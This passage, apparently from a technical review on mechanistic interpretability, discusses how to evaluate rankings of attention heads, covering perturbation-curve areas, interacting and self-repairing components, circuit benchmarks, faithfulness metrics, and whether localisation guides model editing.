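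| Comparison | Is the raw area enough? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Several rankings in one model | Yes, for their order | A random baseline, to show whether any of them is good |
| One ranking method in several models | No | Base accuracy, floor and a random baseline for each model |
| One model on several tasks or prompt formats | No | The same for each task or format |
| An average over models | No | The result in each model, and how many models agree |
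| A ratio of damage from two rankings on the same task and model | Base accuracy cancels out | Enough damage in the denominator to make the ratio stable |

For comparisons between models, a useful score divides a ranking's advantage over random removal by the largest advantage it could have:

$$Q = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AUC}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{random}} - c}$$

A ranking no better than random has a $Q$ of 0, and one whose first removal reduces performance to the floor has a $Q$ close to 1. For ranking A, $Q$ is 0.53 in both the 80% and the 40% model, whether the floor is 0 or 25%. $Q$ also adjusts for the fact that random removal does more damage in some models than in others. But it becomes unstable when the random area is close to the floor, as it will be in any model that can barely do the task.

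With many models, researchers can also plot the raw deletion area against base accuracy. If the relative curve and the floor were the same in every model, the points would lie on a straight line with slope $R$. A model well below the line would be more localised than its base accuracy predicts. A simpler check is to compare models with the same base accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct both answered 77.5% of the pattern questions correctly, so a difference between their areas could not come from base accuracy.

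## What does the AUC miss when components interact or replace one another?

Most rankings score components one at a time, but a perturbation curve removes them together. The individual scores match the combined effect only if the components' effects are additive. When components can replace one another, or work only in combination, correct individual scores can still produce a bad order of removal.

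### Two toy models

Suppose two models each have ten heads and answer 80% of the questions correctly. In each model, eight ordinary heads contribute 1 percentage point each, and the other 72 points come from heads A and B. Either A or B alone is enough for all 72 points in the either-head model, while the both-heads model needs A and B together to get them.

| | Either-head model | Both-heads model |
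|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing only A, or only B | 0 | 72 |
| Loss from removing A and B | 72 | 72 |
| Loss from removing one ordinary head | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the ten single losses | 8 | 152 |
| Deletion area, heads ordered by single loss | 71.6 | 8.4 |
| Deletion area, random order (average) | 53.2 | 26.8 |
| Deletion area, best possible order | 15.6 | 7.6 |

In the either-head model, removing A or B alone has no effect, so a one-at-a-time score ranks both last. When heads are removed in that order, accuracy stays at 72% or above until the last head is gone, and the area is worse than the average for random removal, even though 90% of the accuracy depends on two of the ten heads. A poor AUC therefore does not show that a function is spread out, because the ranking may have missed the heads responsible for it. If accuracy collapses early under even one order, that is enough to show that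 the model depends on a small set of heads.

In the both-heads model, A and B each appear to carry the whole effect. The model loses 90% of its accuracy when either head alone is removed, but adding the two effects counts the same 72 points twice. The AUC ignores the size of the scores, so it does not reflect this double counting. The order with the lowest area removes A first and B last, because B contributes nothing once A is gone, so that order may not rank the heads by importance.

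Restoring heads in a corrupted run has the opposite problem: it can miss heads in the model that needs both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves the general rule for circuits made of OR gates (one input is enough), AND gates (all inputs are needed) and gates that add their inputs. Destroying the signal can miss inputs to OR gates, and restoring it can miss inputs to AND gates.

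The paper also proves that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness includes only one input to each OR gate. In the either-head model, A and the eight ordinary heads reach the full 80% by themselves, so this circuit does perfectly in an insertion test. It does badly in a deletion test, because removing those nine heads leaves B and the model still scores 72%.

Search methods can fail on an OR gate even in a one-layer transformer with two heads. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tested three methods on such a model. Its own method, ACDC, found one of the two heads, and a gradient-based score found neither. A method that learns a mask over the components found one head along with several unnecessary components.

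### Self-repair

In a real language model, removing a head can also change what later components contribute. Researchers call this self-repair when the change makes up for part of the loss. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, named it after the mythical monster that regrows its severed heads. They use a toy model in which a component's output $x$ normally equals the input $u$, and a later component adds $f$:

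$$y = x + f(x,u)$$

Suppose one component outputs $x$, which is normally $u$, a later component outputs $f$, and their sum is $y = x + f$. In self-repair, $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ but becomes $u$ when $x$ is set to 0, so $y$ stays at $u$. In erasure, $f = -x$, so the later component always cancels $x$ and $y$ is always 0. Setting $x$ to 0 leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases. A flat stretch in a deletion curve can therefore mean that the removed heads have replacements, or that their output never affected the answer.

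Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured self-repair while removing heads cumulatively. They used the IOI task and zero-ablated retrieval heads, which attend to the correct name and raise its logit. For each set of heads they compared $D$, the direct contribution that the heads had made to the logit difference, with $H$, the amount by which the logit difference actually fell. The gap has three parts:

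$$D - H = R + B + N$$

$R$ comes from copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of the name the model is about to produce. These heads have less to suppress once the retrieval heads are removed. $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream. Removing the top ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL triggered 0.97 logits of repair, including 0.32 from $R$ and 0.51 from $B$.

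Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after removing heads with a combined direct contribution of 0.5 logits, and found that the amount of repair depended strongly on model size.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repair | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Change in the logit difference | about +0.05 | about −0.38 |
| Suppression in the intact model | about 1.1 | about 0.2 |

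The small model ended slightly above its starting point, while the large one lost most of what the heads had contributed. Comparing deletion curves could make retrieval look less localised in the small model, even though the removed heads had contributed equally in both. Normalising by base accuracy would not correct this. The evidence comes from one task, though Gupta and colleagues found the same trend in a second model family, OPT. Training can also change how much repair occurs. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), fine-tuning a model on the IOI task steadily increased the self-repair of one head, until the pattern changed abruptly.

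Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that "repair" is a misleading description. On their account, the compensating components already oppose a signal in the intact model, and removing the signal releases that opposition, much as a weight drops when someone cuts the rope on the other side of a pulley. To test this, they weakened the signal in steps instead of deleting it. The models had to judge statements true or false, and one or two core neurons carried about half of the effect. The dose $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the core neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when their signal is reversed. If a later component $r$ switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay level and then jump. Ahmad and colleagues instead found approximately straight lines:

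$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Of 81 later neurons and directions in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these had a negative slope, meaning they opposed the core signal. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at doses in between, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Seven of the ten testable heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit followed the same rule, and all seven had negative slopes.

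The proportion of opposing components may not generalise, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose output promotes or suppresses words about truth and falsity. But the straight lines are good evidence, at least on this task, against a mechanism that responds only to damage. They also imply that the amount of apparent repair in a perturbation curve depends on the kind of ablation, since ablating with zeros, means or resampled values removes different amounts of the signal from different prompts.

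Components also commonly oppose one another in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that neighbouring layers write into the stream. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean opposite directions). The reversal grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's contribution, much like the straight lines in the true-or-false task. Ablating a head in such a model may therefore remove output that the next layer would have partly cancelled anyway. However, the study measured whole layers, not individual heads. GPT-2 was also one of the two families without the pattern, so this mechanism cannot explain self-repair in GPT-2.

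### Heads that work against the answer

Removing a copy-suppression head can raise performance above its starting point. Suppose that head P adds 3 to the logit difference, head Q adds 1 and head N subtracts 2, so the full model has a logit difference of 2. The table shows an insertion test for two rankings, with the measurements joined by straight lines.

| Ranking | Logit difference as heads return | CPR | CMD |
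|---|---|---|---|
| By signed effect (P, Q, N) | 0, 3, 4, 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| By absolute effect (P, N, Q) | 0, 3, 1, 2 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The signed ranking scores better on CPR, where higher is better, and the absolute ranking scores better on CMD, where lower is better. In a deletion test, the absolute ranking has the worse area under the curve, even though it correctly places N as the second most influential head.

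Nam and colleagues confirmed that such heads exist in Llama models. When they switched off the heads with the highest interference scores, the correct text became more probable, until no interfering heads were left. Whether a head interferes seems to depend on which other heads are active. On syntax tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, 59.2% of heads had an interference score of at least 0.5 in at least one of ten training runs, but none did in all ten.

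### From single heads to sets

Saha Roy (2026) tested sets of heads directly in *Characterize Then Distill*, using Qwen3-14B, which has 1,600 heads. The model read hospital discharge summaries and wrote diagnosis codes, whose first letter stands for a broad clinical area. Saha Roy ranked heads by how much ablating each one reduced the model's preference for the letter it wrote, after subtracting the head's effect at positions where the model was not choosing a code.

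One test of each set ablated the heads. The other copied their outputs into a run on a different patient's summary, where the model had chosen another letter, and measured how much of the original preference returned.

| Heads in the set | Preference lost, top heads ablated | Preference restored, top heads copied | Preference lost, bottom heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.16 | −0.15 |
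| 8 | 0.62 | 0.67 | −0.36 |
| 40 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 1.57 |

A loss above 1 means the model ended up ranking a different letter higher. Copying random sets of the same sizes restored at most 0.09.

The top three heads restored about 0.05 each, and the next five added about 0.10 each. If the effects were additive and the ranking were correct, later heads could not add more than earlier ones. Either the ranking, which came from ablation, was wrong for the copying test, or the heads work in combination. The jump was larger when the model had to choose between two similar codes, where the top three heads restored 0.05 in total and the top eight, half a percent of all heads, restored 0.69. A researcher who tested only the top three would have found almost no effect.

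Copying the outputs of these eight heads into another run avoids a weakness of the insertion test. If an experimenter kept only the eight heads and ablated the other 1,592, the eight would receive little useful information, because earlier heads normally supply it. They could fail even if they play a part in the decision, so keeping only the top heads is a poor test of whether their outputs are sufficient. But the copied outputs come from a run in which all 1,600 heads were working, so success does not show that the eight could reach the decision by themselves.

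The last column shows that the effect of removing a small set of heads may not predict the effect of removing a larger one. Removing the bottom eight heads strengthened the model's preference by 36%, but removing the bottom 40 reduced it by 89%. Saha Roy attributes this reduction to heads in the larger set that have large general effects. A deletion curve that started from the bottom of this ranking would rise and then fall sharply, and the area under it would average the rise and the fall.

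Exact scores for individual components may still not identify the best set. *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (Mirzanejad, 2026) shows this for tokens rather than heads. The task was to keep four of 24 earlier positions in the text for one attention head to read, while changing the model's next-token probabilities as little as possible. Mirzanejad measured the exact effect of deleting each position on its own, kept the four with the largest effects, and compared them with all 10,626 possible sets of four. Another set was at least 10% better in 55 of 60 cases for SmolLM2, 49 of 60 for Gemma and 60 of 60 for Qwen.

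This happens because an attention head's weights must sum to 1, so dropping some positions gives the others more weight. In one small example, the full output is 2.15. Keeping only the two positions with the highest single scores gives 3.07, because one of them has a large value that the dropped positions had offset. A pair that includes the lowest-scoring position gives 2.21, which is much closer. Attention heads do not share a fixed total in this way, so these failure rates do not carry over to rankings of heads. However, scoring each head alone still cannot always identify the best combination.

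Mirzanejad also tried every swap of one selected position for an unselected one. This takes 80 evaluations, compared with 10,626 for testing every possible set, and it detected 157 of the 164 cases in which a set at least 10% better existed. For eight heads out of 1,600, the same check would take 12,736 evaluations, compared with about $10^{21}$ for every possible set.

### What the remedies cost

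The table gives the compute per prompt for a model with 1,024 heads, and the result each remedy would have in the either-head model.

| Remedy | Compute per prompt | Does it find A and B? |
|---|---|---|
| Score all remaining heads after every removal | 524,800 runs | No |
| Remove the top 50 heads, then score the rest once | 974 further runs | Finds one if the other is in the top 50 |
| Learned mask | One forward and one backward pass per training step | Usually one of them per training run |
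| Gradients adjusted for interactions | 2 forward passes, 1 backward pass | Depends on where the overlap arises |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | 102,400 runs | Yes |

Scoring the heads again after each removal does not solve the problem in the either-head model. At the start, A and B have no effect and the ordinary heads have an effect of 1, so the procedure removes all eight ordinary heads first. B shows an effect only after A is removed. Removing a whole set of suspected heads before scoring the rest avoids this problem if the set includes A or B. Ahmad and colleagues mention concurrent work by Gong and colleagues that finds backup components in this way.

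When a mask is learned, the pressure to close gates can shut A's gate or B's but not both, and which one it shuts may vary between training runs. Taking each head's highest score across several runs would probably find both heads, while taking the lowest could miss both. In the both-heads model, closing either gate destroys performance, so a single run should be enough.

In their circuit localisation paper, Edin and colleagues adjust the gradients instead. They compare the problem to a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot the same prisoner. Stopping either one would not save him, so testing them separately would suggest that neither was responsible. Similarly, when two positions hold the same information inside an attention head, lowering one position's attention score shifts weight to the other, and the output hardly changes.

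Their method, GIM, makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It flattens the attention weights, so that the gradient reflects a change to several positions at once.
- It holds the normalisation factor constant, because the model would otherwise scale up the remaining components when one disappears.
- It halves the gradient wherever two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied together.

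The last change corrects the double counting in the both-heads model. Suppose an input of 3 produces the factors 12 and 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but the ordinary gradient estimates a drop of 360 because it counts the full effect once through each factor.

GIM averaged a CPR of 2.13 on the MIB benchmark, compared with 1.56 for integrated gradients with blended inputs. The two were about equal on CMD. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM better separates positive from negative effects, which would help CPR more than CMD. In separate tests on input words, leaving out the flattened attention weights usually had less effect than leaving out either of the other changes. GIM does not correct for two heads that feed the same saturated neuron, so it could still miss A and B.

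The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, averages a head's effect over all possible orders of removal:

$$\phi_h = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[a(\text{just before removing } h) - a(\text{just after removing } h)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is a random order and $a$ is accuracy. In the either-head model, removing A costs 72 points if B has already gone and nothing otherwise. Each case occurs in half of all orders, so A has a value of 36, as does B. The ordinary heads have a value of 1 each, and the ten values add up to 80, the model's full accuracy.

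Exact Shapley values require testing every subset of heads, but removing heads in random orders gives an estimate. With 100 orders, the standard error for A would be 3.6 points, which is small enough to separate A from the ordinary heads but too large to rank heads with similar values. A study that already uses random removal as a baseline can get these estimates without extra runs if it measures performance after each head is removed.

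The both-heads model has the same Shapley values as the either-head model, so these values do not show whether A and B replace each other or need each other. Removing both heads together distinguishes these cases. The loss from removing both, minus the sum of the losses from removing each alone, is +72 in the either-head model and −72 in the both-heads model. Testing every pair among the 50 highest-ranked heads takes 1,225 runs per prompt, in addition to the 50 single removals.

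## Do high-scoring rankings find known mechanisms or show where to edit?

Rankings that score well on perturbation curves often recover much of a known mechanism, but a good curve does not guarantee this. Locating a behaviour also does not reliably show where to edit the model. The evidence comes from models with built-in circuits, circuits that researchers worked out by hand, and attempts to change a model's factual knowledge.

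### Models with built-in circuits

InterpBench is a collection of small transformers whose circuits are known in advance. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, describe how researchers make most of them:

1. They write a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer.
2. A compiler called Tracr turns the program into transformer weights, so the program determines which components and connections matter.
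3. Compiled weights look unlike those of ordinary models. A further round of training therefore produces a new transformer with the same circuit and more realistic weights.

The list of edges in the circuit then serves as an answer key. A discovery method scores every edge in the model, and the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it.

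The 2023 paper that introduced ACDC used answer keys to compare it with two other search methods. Miller and colleagues later showed that the methods' apparent failures on one compiled transformer came from a key based on a different kind of ablation.

Recent methods score well on a more varied set of models. Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network, which processes a model's wiring diagram, on 25 models with known circuits. On 16 new models, its median AUROC was 0.946, with the middle half of results between 0.841 and 0.980. Another method, which doesn't need known circuits for training, had a median of 0.950. They describe both as competitive with ACDC, attribution patching and other older methods, which they reran on the same models.

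These models are much smaller than ordinary language models. The 16 test models have between 110 and 1,520 edges, compared with about 32,000 in GPT-2 small. InterpBench also has less variety than its size suggests, because 48 of its 84 program-based cases repeat the circuit of one of eight others. An average over the whole benchmark would count those eight circuits many times.

### A high AUROC can hide a poor shortlist

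A high AUROC is easier to reach than it sounds because most edges in a model are outside the circuit. Suppose a model has 1,000 edges, 20 of which belong to the circuit, and a ranking puts 40 edges from outside the circuit first, then the 20 circuit edges, then the rest. Each circuit edge ranks above 940 of the 980 edges outside the circuit, so the AUROC is about 0.96. But a researcher who kept the top 20 edges would have no circuit edges.

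Average precision is stricter. For each true edge, it takes the share of true edges among all those ranked at least as high, then averages these shares over the circuit $\mathcal{C}^*$:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}^*|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{C}^*} \frac{\text{true edges ranked at or above } e}{\text{all edges ranked at or above } e}$$

In the example, average precision is 0.20. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one about 0.02. Average precision is the more useful measure for a claim about a small set of components, because it depends heavily on the top of the ranking.

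Neither measure shows whether a finished circuit is complete. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) counts the edge errors in circuits for 16 InterpBench models. Missed edges made up about 81% of the errors for the paper's own method, 75% for integrated gradients and 72% for plain attribution patching. On average, the paper's method missed 1.90 edges per model and integrated gradients missed 1.65, but even one missing edge can break a circuit.

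### When the curve and the answer key disagree

Mueller and colleagues report both kinds of score for the same methods. The AUROC comes from one model with a built-in IOI circuit. The CMD is averaged over 11 combinations of an ordinary model and a task, and lower is better.

| Method | AUROC, built-in circuit | Average CMD, ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients for edges, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.09 |
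| Attribution patching for edges | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients for edges, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients for nodes | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Attribution patching for nodes | 0.30 | 0.39 |

The information flow routes method was as good at finding the built-in circuit as the method with the best average CMD, but its circuits were far worse at reproducing the behaviour of ordinary models.

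Patching every edge individually gave the most extreme contrast, with an AUROC of 0.28 on the built-in circuit but a nearly perfect CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small. Patching used fewer examples, but this cannot fully explain the low AUROC, since noise would pull the score towards 0.5, not below it. However, the two results come from different models, and the AUROC comes from a single artificial circuit.

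*CircuitKIT* (2026) compares both kinds of evidence on IOI in GPT-2 small. Three gradient-based methods each produced a circuit of the same size, and all three circuits recovered the behaviour completely in a patching test. The results differed when the experimenters kept the circuit and set everything else to zero.

| Method | Recovery by patching | Faithfulness under zero ablation | Overlap with the known circuit |
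|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.000 | 0.883 | 0.600 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0.600 |
| Integrated gradients, adaptive path | 1.000 | 0.217 | 0.667 |

The circuit with the most overlap had the lowest faithfulness. This is only one run on one task, but it shows that one circuit can match the key more closely than another and still score worse under ablation.

### Hand-made answer keys

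For ordinary models, the known mechanisms used to check rankings come from earlier studies. The best known is the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, in which researchers identified 26 attention heads and described their roles, such as moving the correct name to the output or stopping the model from repeating the wrong one.

*Beyond Patching* compares rankings with this list. The top ten heads from the paper's own method were all on the list, and so were the top ten from integrated gradients. Ten heads chosen at random would include about two from the list, because it covers 18% of the model's heads. This is good evidence that both methods put relevant heads first. It is weaker evidence about how they rank the other 16 heads on the list, because a top ten leaves those out.

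Scoring a head as an error because it is missing from the key assumes that the key is complete. In a comparison across twelve tasks, *Beyond Patching* finds seven heads that seem to serve IOI in particular. Six are in the published circuit. The seventh, head 3 in layer 8, could be a false alarm or a head that the original researchers overlooked. The seven heads together had a clear effect on IOI, but this does not show what the unlisted head contributes.

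Geng and colleagues found direct evidence that some published circuits are poor standards. They replaced all activations outside each circuit with activations from other prompts and counted how often the result matched the intact model's answer. The IOI circuit matched 99% of the time, but a published circuit for completing Python documentation matched only 34% of the time. Circuits of the same size as the Python one averaged 36% when found by ACDC and 37% when found by a method that learns a mask over the edges. Both methods would score lower on AUROC for departing from the published circuit, even though their circuits match the model slightly more often.

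Even a built-in circuit can have more than one edge list. For one InterpBench model, the benchmark's graph translates into 30 edges. But the benchmark runs its reference circuits by keeping whole components with all their outgoing connections, so Geng and colleagues needed 587 edges to reproduce that computation. A method's AUROC could change considerably depending on which list the researcher used.

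Some studies report only how many of the known components a method finds. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a program to remove edges from GPT-2 small while preserving its behaviour. For six behaviours that the program had not seen in training, its circuits contained 42 of the 44 components that earlier studies had named. But those circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges, in a graph with only 158 nodes. A circuit that large can include most of the model, so it could contain nearly every named component without singling any out. Khadka also showed that removing the circuits destroyed the behaviours and that random circuits of the same size did not work. Those tests support the choice of edges, but the count of named components adds little evidence unless we know how many a random circuit would contain.

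### Can faithfulness prefer the worse circuit?

When the correct circuit is unknown, researchers usually choose between circuits by faithfulness. Geng and colleagues tested whether this score can identify the better of two circuits with the same number of components. They used four tasks in ordinary language models and ten InterpBench models.

For each circuit $S$, they measured two things on separate sets of 100 prompts. The faithfulness $F(S)$ was the negative KL divergence between the full model's output probabilities and the circuit's. The behavioural score $Q(S)$ was the share of prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. (On Greater-Than, where the model has to complete a range of years with a later year, $Q$ was the share of valid completions.) They measured $Q$ under resampling throughout, with three replacement prompts for each test prompt. A pair is misranked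 if

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

so that faithfulness favours $W$, the circuit with the worse behaviour. Choosing at random would misrank about half of all pairs without ties.

In one experiment, the circuits were made by taking a published or built-in circuit, removing some components and adding the same number from outside it. The edits replaced anywhere from one component to three quarters of the circuit. No search method was involved, so any misranking had to come from the evaluation. For ordinary models, the table shows the percentage of misranked pairs among the edited circuits for each ablation used to measure faithfulness.

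| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than, faithfulness under zero ablation ranked pairs of circuits no better than chance. In the misranked pairs, the circuit ranked higher was worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

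They then compared circuits from four discovery methods, running each method 30 times per task and pairing only circuits from the same method. These are the results for ordinary models:

| Method | Misranked, resampling | Average loss in those pairs (points) | Misranked, mean | Misranked, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.8 | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.1 | 46.2% | 37.6% |
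| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Learned edge mask | 13.2% | 2.0 | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The rates under resampling, from 13.2% to 24.4%, are higher than those for the edited circuits, but the losses are small. With 100 test prompts, one point is one prompt, so the order within many of these pairs might reverse on a new set of prompts. The result is a reason to distrust small differences in faithfulness, and a weaker reason to think that researchers often choose badly flawed circuits.

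Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to "context distortion". A circuit's components normally receive input from the rest of the model, and ablation changes that input. A circuit may then score well because it works with the replacement values, rather than because it reproduces the model's normal computation.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the circuit ranked higher on faithfulness was worse by at least half a point and the error also appeared on new prompts. For each pair, they left both circuits unchanged and tried restoring up to 50 different sets of ablated connections to their normal values. In 96 cases, at least one set made the better circuit rank higher on faithfulness, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

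This is good evidence that the replaced inputs affect which circuit scores highest. But 50 attempts give each ranking many chances to flip. The result would be stronger if the same search rarely overturned rankings that were already correct.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that measuring $Q$ under resampling also limits the study. $Q$ measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's answers in an altered context, not whether the circuit is the real mechanism. The choice also favours resampling in the tables, because faithfulness under resampling and $Q$ use the same kind of ablation. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that zero ablation and resampling favour different circuits. If the researchers had measured $Q$ under zero ablation, resampling might have looked like the unreliable method.

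Each point on an insertion curve is the score of one circuit, so one curve can be higher than another at a given size even though its circuit matches the model's answers less often. This affects claims that a small set of components is sufficient for a behaviour. It matters less for deletion tests, which remove the chosen components and leave the rest intact.

### Different tests answer different questions

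Two tests can also disagree when neither is flawed. Shanklin and colleagues analyse this for explanations that select the important words in an input. One test keeps only the selected words, and another deletes them. Both measure how much the classifier's score drops, but a good explanation should produce a small drop in the first test and a large drop in the second.

Suppose a classifier's score is 0.6 if word A or word B is present, plus 0.3 if word C is present. The full text contains all three and scores 0.9.

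| Selected words | Loss when keeping only these | Loss when deleting these |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0 | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A and C do best on the first test because they are enough to produce the full score, while A and B do best on the second because deleting both removes the larger contribution. Both results are correct, since the tests measure different things.

Shanklin and colleagues break every such test into three choices: which inputs to compare, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. They argue that anyone making these choices has to justify them by the purpose of the explanation. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. The law and the reader's needs help to decide what the reasons in that notice should mean.

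Their framework excludes tests that change the model itself, so it does not cover removing attention heads. But the arithmetic is the same if A, B and C are heads. Averaging the two scores would obscure which claim the evidence supports.

### Can different circuits share one mechanism?

A circuit that differs from the answer key may still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. The experimenters varied only how common the tokens in the sequence were in the model's training data. They ran ACDC three times for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

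The circuits looked specialised. They contained different edges for different bands, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. The functional tests told another story:

- Edges that appeared only in the circuit for one band also improved performance on the other bands.
- In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance.
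- Internal activations from one band could stand in for those from another.

Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits that did the same job. The paper concludes that the search finds one of many equivalent circuits, and that small differences in the input can change which one.

A test that isn't sensitive enough can miss a real difference. To check for this, the experimenters trained small models on a task with two rules, where one cue meant the model should copy from the prompt and another meant it should answer from memory. Ablations confirmed that the rules used different components, and the same procedure detected the difference. On the copying task, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller differences. The experimenters also did not look for specialisation between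 token positions or between features inside a component.

How researchers run a circuit can hide such differences. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of each component in the circuit, instead of only those the method selected. In these experiments, the extra edges raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Circuits with the same components but different edges can then look equally good, even if some of the selected edge sets would fail on their own.

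Sheng and Fu found a similar gap between levels of description when they compared the circuits in their two proof-writing models. The groups of connections overlapped much less than the top heads chosen by a fixed rule, and sometimes hardly more than expected by chance.

These results weaken one part of the localisation claim, that a behaviour depends on an *identifiable* set of components. A steep perturbation curve can show that a small set matters, but another small set may support the behaviour equally well. A low AUROC against one reference circuit is therefore weak evidence against a ranking unless the researcher has also checked whether the alternative circuit works.

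### Does localisation show where to edit?

If a component found by localisation stores the information behind a behaviour, editing that component should be the best way to change the information. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with six billion parameters, could complete correctly.

They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching that restores information in a corrupted run. In one example, the model completes a sentence about the city where the Space Needle stands. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

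$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If restoring the layers around layer 6 brought the probability back to 0.462, the tracing effect for that layer would be 0.5. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that two leading editing methods changed.

For the edits, they used ROME, which alters the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new, false answer, such as a different city. The rewrite score measures how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability the edit achieves:

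$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Facts with a stronger tracing effect at a layer were generally no easier to rewrite there, which is evidence against using tracing to choose where to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so those facts were slightly harder to rewrite. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

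The large share of variation explained by the layer needs careful interpretation, because ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Most of the variation between layers must therefore come from the last layer, where the edits worked less well. Scores so close to the maximum also left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues report the same result with other measures of success, including whether an edit carries over to paraphrases and leaves similar facts unchanged, and with other editing methods, models and datasets.

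Tracing led ROME's developers to a layer that works. They averaged the tracing results over many facts, and the average pointed to the early-to-middle layers. This supports using the average as a rough guide, but it does not help with choosing a layer for a particular fact. The high scores at other layers also suggest that many choices would have worked.

Hase and colleagues also tried making the editing task more like tracing. In the most similar version, the edit had to make the model give the correct answer even though the subject was noisy, just as tracing does. Tracing results were related to editing success in this version, but still explained only a small part of the variation. Always editing the same early-to-middle layer remained a better strategy than using tracing results to choose the layer.

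This could mean that tracing fails to find where a fact is stored, or that it finds the right place while editing succeeds elsewhere. Editing can succeed elsewhere because it only has to put new information into the residual stream early enough to affect the answer, without replacing the old information at its source. In either case, localisation does not identify the best place to edit. Wang and Veitch's successful edits at random attention heads also support this conclusion.

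The experiment concerns only the storage claim. It compared MLP layers for individual facts, not rankings of attention heads, and did not measure perturbation curves. A ranking could therefore still correctly identify the components the model depends on, even if it does not show where to edit.

A direct test of whether a method finds where information is stored requires knowing the location in advance. Researchers can plant a piece of text in chosen weights and then check whether a localisation method finds those weights, as Chang and colleagues did with memorised text. For rankings of heads, a practical test would be to apply the same editing method, with the same amount of computation, to the top-ranked heads and to random heads from the same layers. Only a clear advantage for the top-ranked heads would show that the ranking helps with editing.
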